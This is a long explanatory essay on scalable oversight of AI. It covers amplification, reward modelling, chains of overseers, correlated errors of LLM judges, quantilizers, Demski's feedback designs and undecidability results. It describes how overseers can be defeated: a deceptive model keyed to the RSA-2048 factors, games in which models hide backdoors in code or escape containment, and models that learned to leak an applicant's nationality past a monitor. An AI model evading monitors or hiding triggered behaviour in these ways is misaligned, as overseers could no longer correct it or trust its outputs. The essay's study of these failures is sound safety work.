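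Suppose the question is which of two designs for a public transport system is better. The person might ask how useful each is, what it would cost and what could go wrong. A copy could split the cost question into building, maintenance and disruption. Nobody has to know the answer to the original question, only how to divide it and weigh the parts.

If all goes well, the system ends up approximating an "exponentially large team of copies" of the person. AI safety researchers call this ideal *HCH*, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question after consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in the same way. If each person consults ten copies and the consulting goes three levels down, 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people work on the answer.

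HCH contains no machine whose judgement needs checking. But all 1,111 people in it are the same person, so if that person thinks digits cancel, none of them will object.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five toy problems, with a simple program in place of the person. In one, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the system has to work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. The program splits a question about 32 shuffles into two questions about 16. The system learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the right answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of right answers. This is good evidence that the cycle can be stable, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether people can divide real problems this way.

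Accuracy slipped slightly with each level, because each answer depends on the smaller answers under it. Suppose every question depends on two simpler ones, and the simplest answers are right 99% of the time. A question six levels up depends on 64 of them, and all 64 are right only 0.99^64, or about 53%, of the time. Training has to keep the error rate well below 1% or include some way to correct errors.

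*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the copies also oversee the system itself during training. They could then catch a system that gives good answers for bad reasons, if they can see those reasons.

The other proposal, *recursive reward modelling*, helps people judge work rather than do it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a user who trains a first agent with ordinary feedback. That agent helps the user evaluate the work of a more capable agent, which then helps evaluate the next. Without help, for example, a user training an AI novelist would have to read every draft. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, which are all easier tasks than writing a novel.

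The method relies on judging work being easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. Asking for an explanation as well usually makes checking easier than answering again. The list of things to check also has to be complete. If no assistant checks the characters, training may push them in any direction. One agent could draft the list and another could look for omissions, though both might overlook the same thing.

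Leike and colleagues compare the case for such a chain to mathematical induction. If the first agent is trustworthy, and every trustworthy agent reliably leads to a trustworthy successor, then all of them are trustworthy. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes grow along the chain or die out.

### How long should a chain be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to put numbers on this. They study *nested oversight*, in which each system, once judged trustworthy, oversees the next and stronger one. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that is trying to defeat the oversight. Both sides have an Elo rating, as in chess:

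chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. The overseer has to win at every step, so

chance that the chain works = chance at step 1 × chance at step 2 × … × chance at the last step

Suppose people want to oversee a system whose general ability is 400 points above that of the best system they trust. They can do this in one step or go through systems of intermediate ability. Assume that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a system's rating in either role.

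The result depends on which role is easier. If an overseer would have a 400-point lead over an equally able opponent, a single step to an opponent 400 points more able cancels that lead, and oversight succeeds half the time. With two steps, each opponent is only 200 points more able than its overseer, so the overseer keeps a 200-point lead and wins about 76% of the time. Both steps succeed 57.7% of the time.

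| Steps | Overseer has a 400-point lead at equal ability | Overseer has no lead at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 30.6% | 0.03% |

Shorter steps are safer but still carry some risk. An overseer with a 400-point lead still loses one game in eleven, so a long chain of tiny steps will probably fail at some point. With no lead, the overseer has only about an even chance of winning at even the tiniest step. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best in that case.

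Longer chains are more useful when the gap in ability is wide. If the gap is 1,000 points and the overseer has the same 400-point lead at equal ability, one step works 3.1% of the time. Five steps work 25.3% of the time, which is about eight times as often but still means failing about three-quarters of the time.

To see what real ratings look like, the researchers had language models play four games against one another. They fitted lines to the results, then calculated how often the best chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points:

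| Game | Overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player with a secret role | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All the estimates fall further as the gap widens.

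These percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. The researchers played only single steps and multiplied the results, as if the steps were independent. They measured general ability by a public ranking of chatbots, and the models date from early 2025 or before. They also told the overseen model to act as an opponent in every game. The figures therefore describe a chain that faces a hostile system at each step, though most systems may not be hostile at all.

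The trade-off between few risky steps and many safer ones doesn't depend on the exact figures. Engels and colleagues point out that it also applies over time. If developers need a new chain for each generation of AI and each chain works 90% of the time, the chance that the first seven all work is 48%.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

Multiplying the chances assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. This may be too pessimistic for a chain in which every step has to succeed. If the two 76% steps always failed together because of the same weakness, the chain would work 76% of the time instead of 57.7%.

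People often add a checker for a different purpose, to catch what another checker missed. Mistakes that the checkers share make the new one less useful as a backup. In the earlier calculation for DeepSeek's meta-verifier, five assessments that are each right 80% of the time produce a majority that is right 94% of the time. Suppose instead that the model gets 15% of cases wrong in a way that every copy repeats, and is right 94% of the time on the rest. A single assessment is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority of five is right only 85% of the time, and using a hundred copies would not improve on that.

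Using different models ought to help, since companies train them separately. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and the most common human label counted as correct.

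Kohli first measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. The correlation between two judges is 0 if knowing where one goes wrong reveals nothing about the other, and 1 if they go wrong on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

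Nine judges were therefore worth about two independent ones. The first five were already worth 1.96, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would have been if each judge had kept its own error rates but made its errors independently. The panel fell 22 points short of that on the main test, and did about as well as its best member. Two more tests gave similar results, one with other sentence pairs and one on choosing the likelier of two explanations:

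| Test | Panel of nine | Panel if errors were independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| Other sentence pairs | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| Likelier explanation | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |

(Finding the best judge requires the right answers, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for someone who doesn't have them.)

Agreement among the judges was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. When all nine gave the same answer on the main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, and giving more accurate judges more weight hardly helped. The most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies.

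Ambiguity in the sentences can't fully explain the judges' shared mistakes, though some may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. Even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. People also share mistakes, but less than the judges do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found much the same with newer models and a design closer to a second level of checking. A cheap model that only outputs probabilities judges whether a piece of work meets a criterion, and passes its uncertain verdicts to a language model that can reason in writing. The language models repeated 96.0% of one cheap model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's, even though the two kinds of model work very differently. If their errors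 were independent, they would have matched about half the time.

Escalating the uncertain verdicts therefore raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose which verdicts to escalate. It did save a lot of money. Most of the AI judges gave lower marks than people did, so some of the shared errors may come from unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. A second AI judge wouldn't catch those errors either.

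### Judging a model that is better than the judge

The system at the top of a chain is usually the newest and most capable, so its judges may well be worse at the task than it is. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on how much such judges can help measure how good a model is.

They assume that people correct for the judge's bias by having experts check a small sample. Say a judge approves 85% of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts check 200 of them and approve 78%, while the judge approves 84% of the same 200. The judge is about 6 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 85 − 6 = 79%. How precise this is depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts':

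greatest possible saving in expert labels = 1 ÷ (1 − correlation²)

Now suppose the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that the squared correlation is then at most 0.5, so the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The 200 expert labels can therefore be worth at most 400, however many answers the judge reads.

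If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge could also be right 90% of the time by approving every answer, but its verdicts would be useless. A much better judge with the same accuracy might catch every wrong answer and err only by rejecting right ones. Half of its rejections would still be false alarms, and it would reduce the need for expert labels by a factor of only 1.8.

In tests on exam questions and chatbot conversations, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The theorem applies to any source of verdicts, including poorly instructed human raters. It should therefore apply to a panel, or to a judge checked by a meta-verifier, if the final verdicts are still no more accurate than the model being judged.

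But the theorem covers only measuring a model's average performance. A judge can still be useful for finding particular errors or training. The limit also rises as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can save up to a factor of four. The limit may hardly matter for tasks that are much easier to judge than to do, which are the tasks Leike and colleagues designed their chain for.

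### Making the judge an adviser

Extra levels of AI checking can also do harm if people trust the result more than they should. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence, because the same blind spots pass from one system to the next. In their economic model, the cost of doing a task with AI keeps falling while the cost of human verification doesn't, so companies are increasingly tempted to use AI for the verification too. Their argument is theoretical, but the 9.1% error rate on unanimous verdicts is a measured example of what it predicts.

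In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) recommends keeping AI judges but taking away their authority to decide. Wahi ran systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an AI that reviewed contracts or computer code. Each proposed change had to pass fixed checks, such as a limit on the number of edits and a test that the output would still have the right format. A judge model then read the change. It could reject a change that had passed the checks, but couldn't override a failed check. Finally, the system tried the new instructions on its training cases and undid the change if performance fell.

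Over about fifty rounds, the automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of these, and those six made performance worse, in one case reducing the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading a change was evidently a poor way to predict its effects. In this case, feedback on results could correct a judge of reasoning because the results were quick to measure.

Fixed checks catch only what somebody thought to list, and they depend on correct data. In one of Wahi's systems, a fault in loading the human labels marked a contract with missing tax clauses as acceptable. The AI had correctly flagged the contract, so the system deleted the tax rules from the AI's instructions to make its output match the label.

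### When another level adds information

The formula for updating odds, introduced at the start with the pupil's fractions, gives a way to decide whether another checker is worth having. Suppose that 90% of the solutions a first judge approves are right, which is odds of 9 to 1. A second judge then approves a solution as well:

new odds = 9 × (share of the right solutions it approves ÷ share of the wrong solutions it approves)

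Both shares refer only to solutions that the first judge has approved. If the second judge approves 95% of the right ones and also 95% of the wrong ones, the odds that a solution is right stay at 9 to 1, so its approval adds no information. If it approves only 20% of the wrong ones, the odds rise to about 43 to 1, which means about 98% of the solutions that pass both judges are right.

A checker's overall accuracy therefore matters less than how often it catches the errors that got past the level below. A checker with a different job from that level may be good at catching them. Nie and colleagues' validator, for example, was much better at judging single reported errors than whole solutions. A checker can also gather evidence that the judge below never had. By running a program, it can find a fault that nine judges missed when they only read the code. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes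 judges that rule on whatever material they receive from evaluators that run explicit checks.

Another copy of the same model, given the same text and question, will usually add little after the first few votes. A more capable model may add more, though in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests each company's more expensive model repeated the cheap models' errors.

Developers can estimate the second judge's value by collecting cases where the first judge was wrong and counting how many the second one catches. The estimate will probably be too high, because the collection can include only mistakes that somebody has already found.

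## Can one system accept correction at every level, including its own judge?

Abram Demski wants a single learner that accepts whole-process feedback, so that people can correct its judging as well as its answers without adding another judge to the chain. A school run this way would treat a teacher's wrong mark as a reason to change how the teacher marks, and perhaps also how inspectors judge teachers and how the school chooses inspectors.

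### What the learner would need

*Learning Normativity* proposes *learning at all levels*, where a system learns everything from what people value to how to judge methods for finding that out, and no level is permanently fixed.

Demski also wants *sharing between levels*, so that feedback at one level informs the others. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is a good starting rule at nearly every level. Malign hypotheses look much the same at each level, so learning to spot them at one should help a system spot them at the others. Demski wants the system to *generalise* from corrections too, so that rejecting one bad hypothesis counts against similar ones.

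Demski's most demanding condition is *reinterpretable feedback*, which means that the system can revise its interpretation of past corrections. It might learn that someone's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, that people who call a plan "weird" sometimes mean unusual and sometimes bad, or that people who say they don't understand a plan often mean they don't endorse it.

This flexibility is risky, because a system that can reinterpret any correction can explain away the ones it should obey. In *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), Demski therefore adds that people must always be able to correct a system that goes off course.

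Jérémy reviewed the agenda in 2021 with two other researchers and found none of its ways of ending the regress satisfying. Putting every level into one learner, for example, assumes that the levels contain a finite amount of useful information. Different systems that examine themselves might also reach different conclusions about the same feedback. The reviewers didn't count this heavily against Demski, since a research agenda can describe open problems without solving them.

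### Optimising only a little

Demski's first attempts to meet these conditions use *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the actions in a *safe distribution* by score and picks at random from the best few per cent, rather than choosing the action with the highest score. The safe distribution might contain the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one.

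Suppose someone asks an AI to make money on the stock market. A system that looks for the most profitable plan might find one that also crashes the market. A quantilizer probably wouldn't choose that plan, because human investors hardly ever do such things.

If a fraction c of the actions in the safe distribution are catastrophic, the worst case is that all of them score well enough to be in the top fraction q. This gives the limit

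chance of catastrophe ≤ c ÷ q

For example, if one action in 1,000 is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top 100, the chance of catastrophe is at most 1 in 100. Picking from the top tenth therefore raises the risk at most tenfold compared with picking from the whole distribution. Taylor shows that the same limit applies to expected harm, and that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that stay within it.

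*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when such guarantees hold. A designer's scoring rule usually leaves some things out. The guarantee can hold even if these make an action far worse than its score suggests, but only if there is a limit on how much better they can make one. Otherwise, a few actions with huge hidden benefits could make the safe distribution look fine on average despite serious hidden harms elsewhere. The quantilizer might then select the harmful actions and miss the beneficial ones.

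Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed scoring rules. In one, a simulated creature was supposed to hop forwards, but its score depended on how far it leaned forwards. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximising agent in all three games.

But imitating all the demonstrations was an even simpler way to avoid the maximiser's mistakes, and a quantilizer clearly beat this only in the hopping game. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, including in pinball, the only game for which the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly, so they didn't quite match the theory.

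A quantilizer also needs people to supply the scoring rule, the safe distribution and q. Demski proposed using more quantilizers to choose these.

### Packages that select other packages

In the design from *Learning Normativity*, each candidate is a package with four parts: an answer to the user's question, a rule for scoring packages, a safe distribution of packages, and a value of q. To select a new package, the system draws three existing ones at random and runs a quantilizer with the scoring rule from the first, the safe distribution from the second, and q from the third.

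Doing this many times produces a new population of packages, which the system uses to make the next population. The system repeats the process until another round would leave the mix of packages unchanged. This *stationary distribution* is a fixed point like the one in Lipman's theorem, where adding a level makes no difference, so a single population can stand in for an endless series of judges.

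A toy version shows how much the result depends on the start. Suppose every package is either sound or unsound, and a new package is sound whenever at least two of the three behind it are. If a fraction p of the packages are sound, the fraction in the next round will be

3p² − 2p³

| Round | Sound packages, starting at 60% | Sound packages, starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% |
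| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |

Both populations stabilise, one as entirely sound and the other as entirely unsound. Demski expects the full design to have many "crazy fixed points" too, so people need a way to steer it towards a good one.

They do this through the starting population. The system keeps a weight for each possible starting population, and lowers the weight of those that tend to lead to packages people have criticised. The criticism can concern any level:

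| Correction | Packages it counts against |
|---|---|
| 16/65 isn't 1/5 | Those that give this answer |
| Striking out digits isn't a valid method | Those whose scoring rule rewards it |
| Sensible methods look like these examples | Those whose safe distribution doesn't fit the examples |
| Don't trust judges who accept digit-striking | Those whose scoring rule gives such judges high marks |

Scoring rules can also examine the code inside other packages, so people can teach the system to mark down suspicious code. All this would take an enormous amount of computation, because the system would have to run a large tree of quantilizers many times to find out what a starting population leads to.

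### Founders who leave no trace

Demski was at first optimistic that this design had no unsupervised top level, but then found one in the starting population. Similarly, a school's founders might write a textbook that says digits cancel, hire honest teachers who trust it, and then retire. An inspector who later interviewed the staff would find nobody dishonest, but the pupils would still learn the wrong method.

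Malign packages in the starting population could do something similar. They could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs, and those successors could pass the bugs on. By the time the population settled, the malign packages would be gone, so people couldn't correct the system by rejecting them.

People could reject the malign packages in the starting population directly, but the system would learn little from this. Rejecting a later package also counts against whatever helped to select it. Nothing selected the starting packages, so rejecting one counts only against that package.

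Demski's only suggestion was to restrict the starting populations to those that are already stationary. Malign founders would then still be present at the end, and rejecting them would count against everything that helps to select them. But Demski didn't know how to find such populations without running the process, which would mean running code that might be malign. Malign code could be dangerous even if the system gave it almost no weight, because it might exploit a flaw in the computer.

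The design also failed the condition about reinterpreting feedback, because it used a fixed rule to turn each correction into a change in weights. A system that learned to understand people better would still respond to their corrections in the same way.

### Literal at first, flexible later

*Recursive Quantilizers II* tries to fix both problems. It replaces the packages with question-answering systems, which people can ask for a scoring rule, a safe distribution or an answer to an ordinary question. People supply the scoring rule and safe distribution for the first round. In later rounds, these come from two systems drawn independently from the previous round, so no system judges itself.

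The first scoring rule takes feedback literally. It might turn each explicit rating into a number and ignore any comments. If trainers mark down a manipulative answer, the first round rules out systems that would give it. Trainers can also mark down systems that fail to penalise manipulation, and systems that fail to penalise *those* systems. Later rounds should interpret feedback better, including when people didn't mean exactly what they said.

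People's feedback therefore always affects the result, but the final interpretation can be much more sophisticated than the first one. The feedback also affects the first generation, which the system selects using a scoring rule that people wrote and examples they labelled. Some of those examples would show a person inspecting a system's code or watching it run, and marking the steps that look wrong.

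To make this more practical, Demski borrows from iterated amplification. Quantilizing slowly produces better systems, training teaches a faster model to generate similar ones, and the next round of quantilizing starts from that model. But instead of relying on a person to divide each question, the system may find a better way to reason, as long as it meets the standards it has learned from people.

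This could remove a limit on what the system can do, since people may not be good enough at dividing hard questions, but it also takes those decisions away from people. Demski warns that if trainers run too many rounds before giving enough feedback, the system "can easily stop listening to human feedback on important matters" because it is sure that people are mistaken.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a related problem. If the order of the feedback matters, a few bad early corrections could lock in a bad way of interpreting the rest. But if the order doesn't matter, it is hard to see how earlier feedback could help the system interpret later feedback.

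Demski replied that trainers could restart the process whenever they added feedback. The system would read all the feedback literally in the first round and reread it with a better understanding in each later round, so no correction would have extra influence because it came first. Restarting so often would be impractical, but Demski thought a real system could try to approximate it. Shah still didn't follow how the proposal avoided the problem, and the discussion ended there.

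### A risk limit that disappears

Demski ended the same post by doubting that quantilizers were the right starting point. One reason is that the limit on risk gets worse with every round. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 in the first safe distribution is catastrophic, q is always 0.1, and each round's results become the next round's safe distribution:

| Round | Catastrophic share of the safe distribution | Limit on risk after picking from the top tenth |
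|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | At most 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | At most 0.1 | 1 |

After three rounds, the theory no longer guarantees any limit below 100% on the chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe may still be unlikely, but that guarantee was the main reason to use quantilizers.

The guarantee could survive if the judges improved quickly enough. Suppose better standards made each new safe distribution 20 times safer than the previous round's results. Quantilizing would then multiply the risk by ten, so the limit would halve each round, from 0.01 to 0.005 to 0.0025. Those limits would never add up to more than 0.02. Demski hoped for an argument like this, but didn't know how to show that judges would improve enough.

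Random choices can also move the system's values away from what people wanted. Each new system depends on a scoring rule from one earlier system and a safe distribution from another, and if either is bad enough, the new system will be bad. In another toy version, a new system is sound only if both of the systems behind it are. If 99% are sound at the start, the share falls over six rounds to 98%, 96%, 92%, 85%, 72% and 53%. This rule roughly doubles small errors each round, whereas the earlier toy rule corrected them because two sound packages could outvote an unsound one.

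The supposedly safe distribution might also be unsafe. Suppose one random system in a million is highly capable and has the right values, while ten in a million are just as capable but have coherent values that people would hate. Finding the good one means picking from roughly the top millionth, so c ÷ q is 10 and the theory offers no protection.

In a comment on the post, Demski suggested searching only among systems similar to the current one. Quantilizing would then only have to improve a good system, rather than find one among random candidates. The system would stop if it couldn't find an improvement. Each new system might also need to have at most half its predecessor's risk of catastrophe.

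But "similar" is hard to define safely. A system could give the same answers as its predecessor except for recommending that its own successor reverse its values. The estimates of risk would also come from earlier systems, so one bad estimate could lead to a catastrophe.

### Can people give feedback about judging judges?

Shah also doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels. People thinking about abstract standards often miss things that would be obvious to them in a particular case. Shah asked why one shouldn't build a system with only five levels if nobody can give useful feedback above the fifth.

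Demski said in the discussion of *Recursive Quantilizers II* that the system must be able to *accept* feedback at any level, but doesn't need to receive it at every level. Some advice applies at every level, such as how to reason about probabilities or recognise a malign hypothesis. The same system has to answer questions at all levels, so training that corrects it at one level is likely to affect the others. Where people run out of things to say, the system should work out what they would say if they could keep more levels in mind, instead of imitating their confusion.

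That may be the right goal, but the system needs to know a lot about good reasoning before it can pursue that goal. If the system is wrong about which human judgements are mistakes, its idea of a wiser person's feedback will be wrong in the same way.

Shah preferred less ambitious methods. A simple training method can produce a model that interprets instructions in a much more sophisticated way than the method does. Developers could also let an AI act freely only in situations on an approved list, have it do something safe in all others, and extend the list as they gained confidence. Shah expected any fixed way of interpreting feedback to fail eventually, but perhaps not until AI was well beyond human ability. People could then use that AI to help design the next one.

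Demski thought this left too little room for mistakes. Developers might underestimate a system's capabilities, and even an AI slightly smarter than any person, with slightly wrong values, could do a lot of damage, for example by steering AI safety research in a bad direction.

Later language models support part of Shah's case, because fairly simple feedback has taught them to understand vague instructions. But understanding what people mean doesn't ensure that a model acts on it. The same kind of training taught models to write loan summaries that passed the monitor while still revealing the applicant's nationality.

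### An earlier version as the overseer

In the discussion of *Learning Normativity*, Evan Hubinger proposed using a person assisted by an earlier version of the model as the overseer. Training would use this overseer's judgements of the model's reasoning and also teach the model to imitate those judgements. A later version of the model could then help the person with the next round of oversight.

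Hubinger had described the approach in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). One of its examples shows why testing a model's behaviour isn't enough. A deceptive model could behave well until its input contained the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factorise. Testers couldn't set off the bad behaviour because they couldn't write the input. But they could *describe* it, and the overseer could examine the model to estimate how it would respond. For each situation that testers describe, the overseer would estimate

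risk = chance that the situation arises × chance that the model then behaves unacceptably

The overseer is partly made from the model, so a malign model could produce a malign overseer. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem and suggests solving it by using an older version of the model that people trust. Suppose a model would need at least 1,000 more training steps to learn to deceive its former self. A trusted version could then oversee the next 999 steps. If it found a problem, the halving search described earlier would locate the step where the problem began in about ten tests, and trainers could resume from just before that step.

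The method only has to work on models that training might actually produce. If the overseer catches problems early, the badly malign models that could fool it never arise. But this requires knowing how long a model takes to learn to deceive, and the first version has to be trustworthy. The chains of assistants proposed by Leike and colleagues need a similarly trustworthy starting point.

Demski accepted that a model trained through amplification can take feedback at many levels, because people can ask it how to answer a question as well as what the answer is. But the person at the centre still decides which questions to ask. Demski wrote that if people noticed a systematic flaw in how HCH reasons, they would have no systematic way to correct it.

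### Working out what the trainer meant

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had worked on a different way to make feedback reinterpretable, which he described in *communication prior as alignment strategy*. The system starts by assuming that somebody is trying to tell it something. When it receives a message, it considers why the person chose that message instead of another.

In a simplified version of Wentworth's example, Alice has a red triangle, a red circle or a blue square, and can send Bob only the word "red", "round" or "blue". She says "red". Taken literally, this means the triangle and the circle are equally likely. But if Alice had the circle, she could have said "round", which describes only the circle. Bob can therefore conclude that she has the triangle.

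A learner could treat corrections the same way. If a teacher writes "now try 16/65" beside a pupil's answer, the teacher is literally asking the pupil to simplify one more fraction. A pupil who wonders why the teacher chose that fraction may realise that their own method is wrong.

The reasoning can go on indefinitely, because Alice chooses her words according to how she expects Bob to interpret them, and he knows this. Wentworth turns the series into a fixed point:

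Bob's final belief = his literal interpretation, updated on Alice having chosen the message that makes his final belief most accurate

Several beliefs may satisfy this condition, so Wentworth selects one by starting from the literal interpretation and repeating the update until nothing changes. Real people don't reason this carefully, so an AI would need a realistic model of how they choose their words.

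The AI could even treat its own program as a message from its programmers. If it found a bug, it could work out what they had intended and do that instead. Wentworth hopes that any program and model of people that are close enough to right would lead to the intended behaviour. But the AI still has to start close enough, and Wentworth says the approach solves almost none of the core problems of alignment, such as how to point an AI at human values.

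Demski liked the idea but thought it was the wrong place to start, because the designers would have to build in a particular model of communication that the system might never get beyond. Wentworth largely agreed and added that there was essentially no theory to show that an AI could get beyond that first model. A system in which everything is open to revision also has no fixed assumptions to fall back on if it goes wrong.

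### Letting the trainer into the market

Demski also complained that quantilizers select one system at a time. A group of partial experts, each good at some subjects, might be a better model of reasoning. *Logical induction* works more like such a group. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

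"Logical Induction" treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it's false. The share's price is the probability the system gives the statement. Simple programs called *traders* buy and sell at these prices. The system reasons well if no trader that runs reasonably fast and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

For example, suppose the system charged 50 cents for a share in each statement of the form "this digit of π is a 7", for digits too far along to calculate quickly. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold these shares would receive 50 cents for each and pay out 10 cents on average, making 40 cents per share forever. A good price therefore has to approach 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is far too inefficient for practical use, and its good properties may take a very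 long time to appear.

In 2024 Demski used this market to define what it would mean if people could correct everything. A system has *complete feedback* if the trainer can insert any trader. The trainer can then oppose hypotheses as well as particular predictions, because an inserted trader can calculate another trader's trades and make the opposite ones. Demski would also consider letting the trainer change traders' influence directly.

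Ordinary rewards can't rule out the hypothesis that whatever earns reward is good, but the trainer could, for instance, insert a trader that bets against it.

Demski wants the system to accept all the feedback it has already received, but not to trust every correction it expects to receive. In particular, it should learn to give no weight to approval it could get only by manipulating the trainer, so that it would have no reason to seek such approval.

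Demski presents complete feedback as necessary but not sufficient for safety. A trader that starts with enough influence could still manipulate the trainer into giving it more, unless the trainer notices and opposes this. A system might also modify itself to ignore corrections that it wrongly considers illegitimate. When a reader asked for the mathematics, Demski agreed that the idea needed a better write-up. Which of logical induction's guarantees would still hold was also an open question.

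Steven Byrnes objected that logical induction is about beliefs, whereas correcting an AI is mainly about what it wants, so making an AI believe that the sky is green would be an odd example of control. Demski replied that the market can represent desires too, and that beliefs need supervision anyway because people act on an AI's predictions, so a prediction can change the world. Someone could also turn a system that only answers questions into something like an agent by asking it what to do next.

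Byrnes also worried that human corrections could conflict with training. If training keeps adjusting an AI to make its beliefs more accurate, and the trainer inserts a false belief, training may circumvent it. This is a serious problem for corrections that contradict the evidence, but not all of them do. If an AI acts on its predictions, it will be right whether it predicts that it will stand up or stay seated. Since either prediction would be accurate, Byrnes had no objection to letting the trainer decide which one the AI should make.

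They also disagreed about how many kinds of hypothesis an advanced AI needs. Demski argued that any sufficiently varied set will include hypotheses that behave like agents, and that checking predictions against the facts can't rule them out. Byrnes thought designers could avoid this by limiting the AI's model of the world to something like a Bayesian network, a map of how events influence one another. Any agency would then come from the rest of the system.

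## Can a supervisor be proved reliable?

Demski's designs needed a good starting point, and people had to judge for themselves whether they had one. A mathematical proof that a supervisor works would give stronger assurance, because anyone can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Some theorems about computation limit what can be proved about a supervisor, but they rule out less than people sometimes conclude.

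### No verifier works on every program

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. For any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as simplifying every fraction correctly, no single program can read any program's code and always determine correctly whether that program has the property.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue informally that no verifier can correctly label every program "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose such a verifier existed. Someone could then write a program that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the program's own code. The program misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" and behaves perfectly if it is "unsafe", so the verifier is wrong either way.

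Banning such contrived programs wouldn't help much, because the standard proof doesn't need them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) sets out that proof. For any program X, we can write a new program that runs X first and starts simplifying fractions only after X has stopped. The new program simplifies every fraction correctly if X stops, and never gives an answer if X runs forever. A perfect verifier of fraction programs could therefore tell whether any program X ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

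Whether a program stops can depend on very hard mathematics. Suppose X searches for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is at least 3, and stops when it finds some. By Fermat's Last Theorem, it never will. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem, and the computer-checkable version that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is 13 million lines long, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides every program, but it still allows a proof about one program, especially one designed to make proofs easy.

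### A tower of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to make the informal regress argument about oversight mathematical. Suppose a general AI system has a supervisor, which has its own supervisor, and so on. A supervisor weaker than the system below it can inspect only part of that system's behaviour, so the system could misbehave in the part the supervisor misses. A supervisor strong enough to follow everything is itself a general system, so certifying it is the same undecidable problem as certifying the original system. The top supervisor in any finite chain therefore stays uncertified, and every certificate from the levels below depends on it. Gumbau Mezquita applies this conclusion to proposals including iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling.

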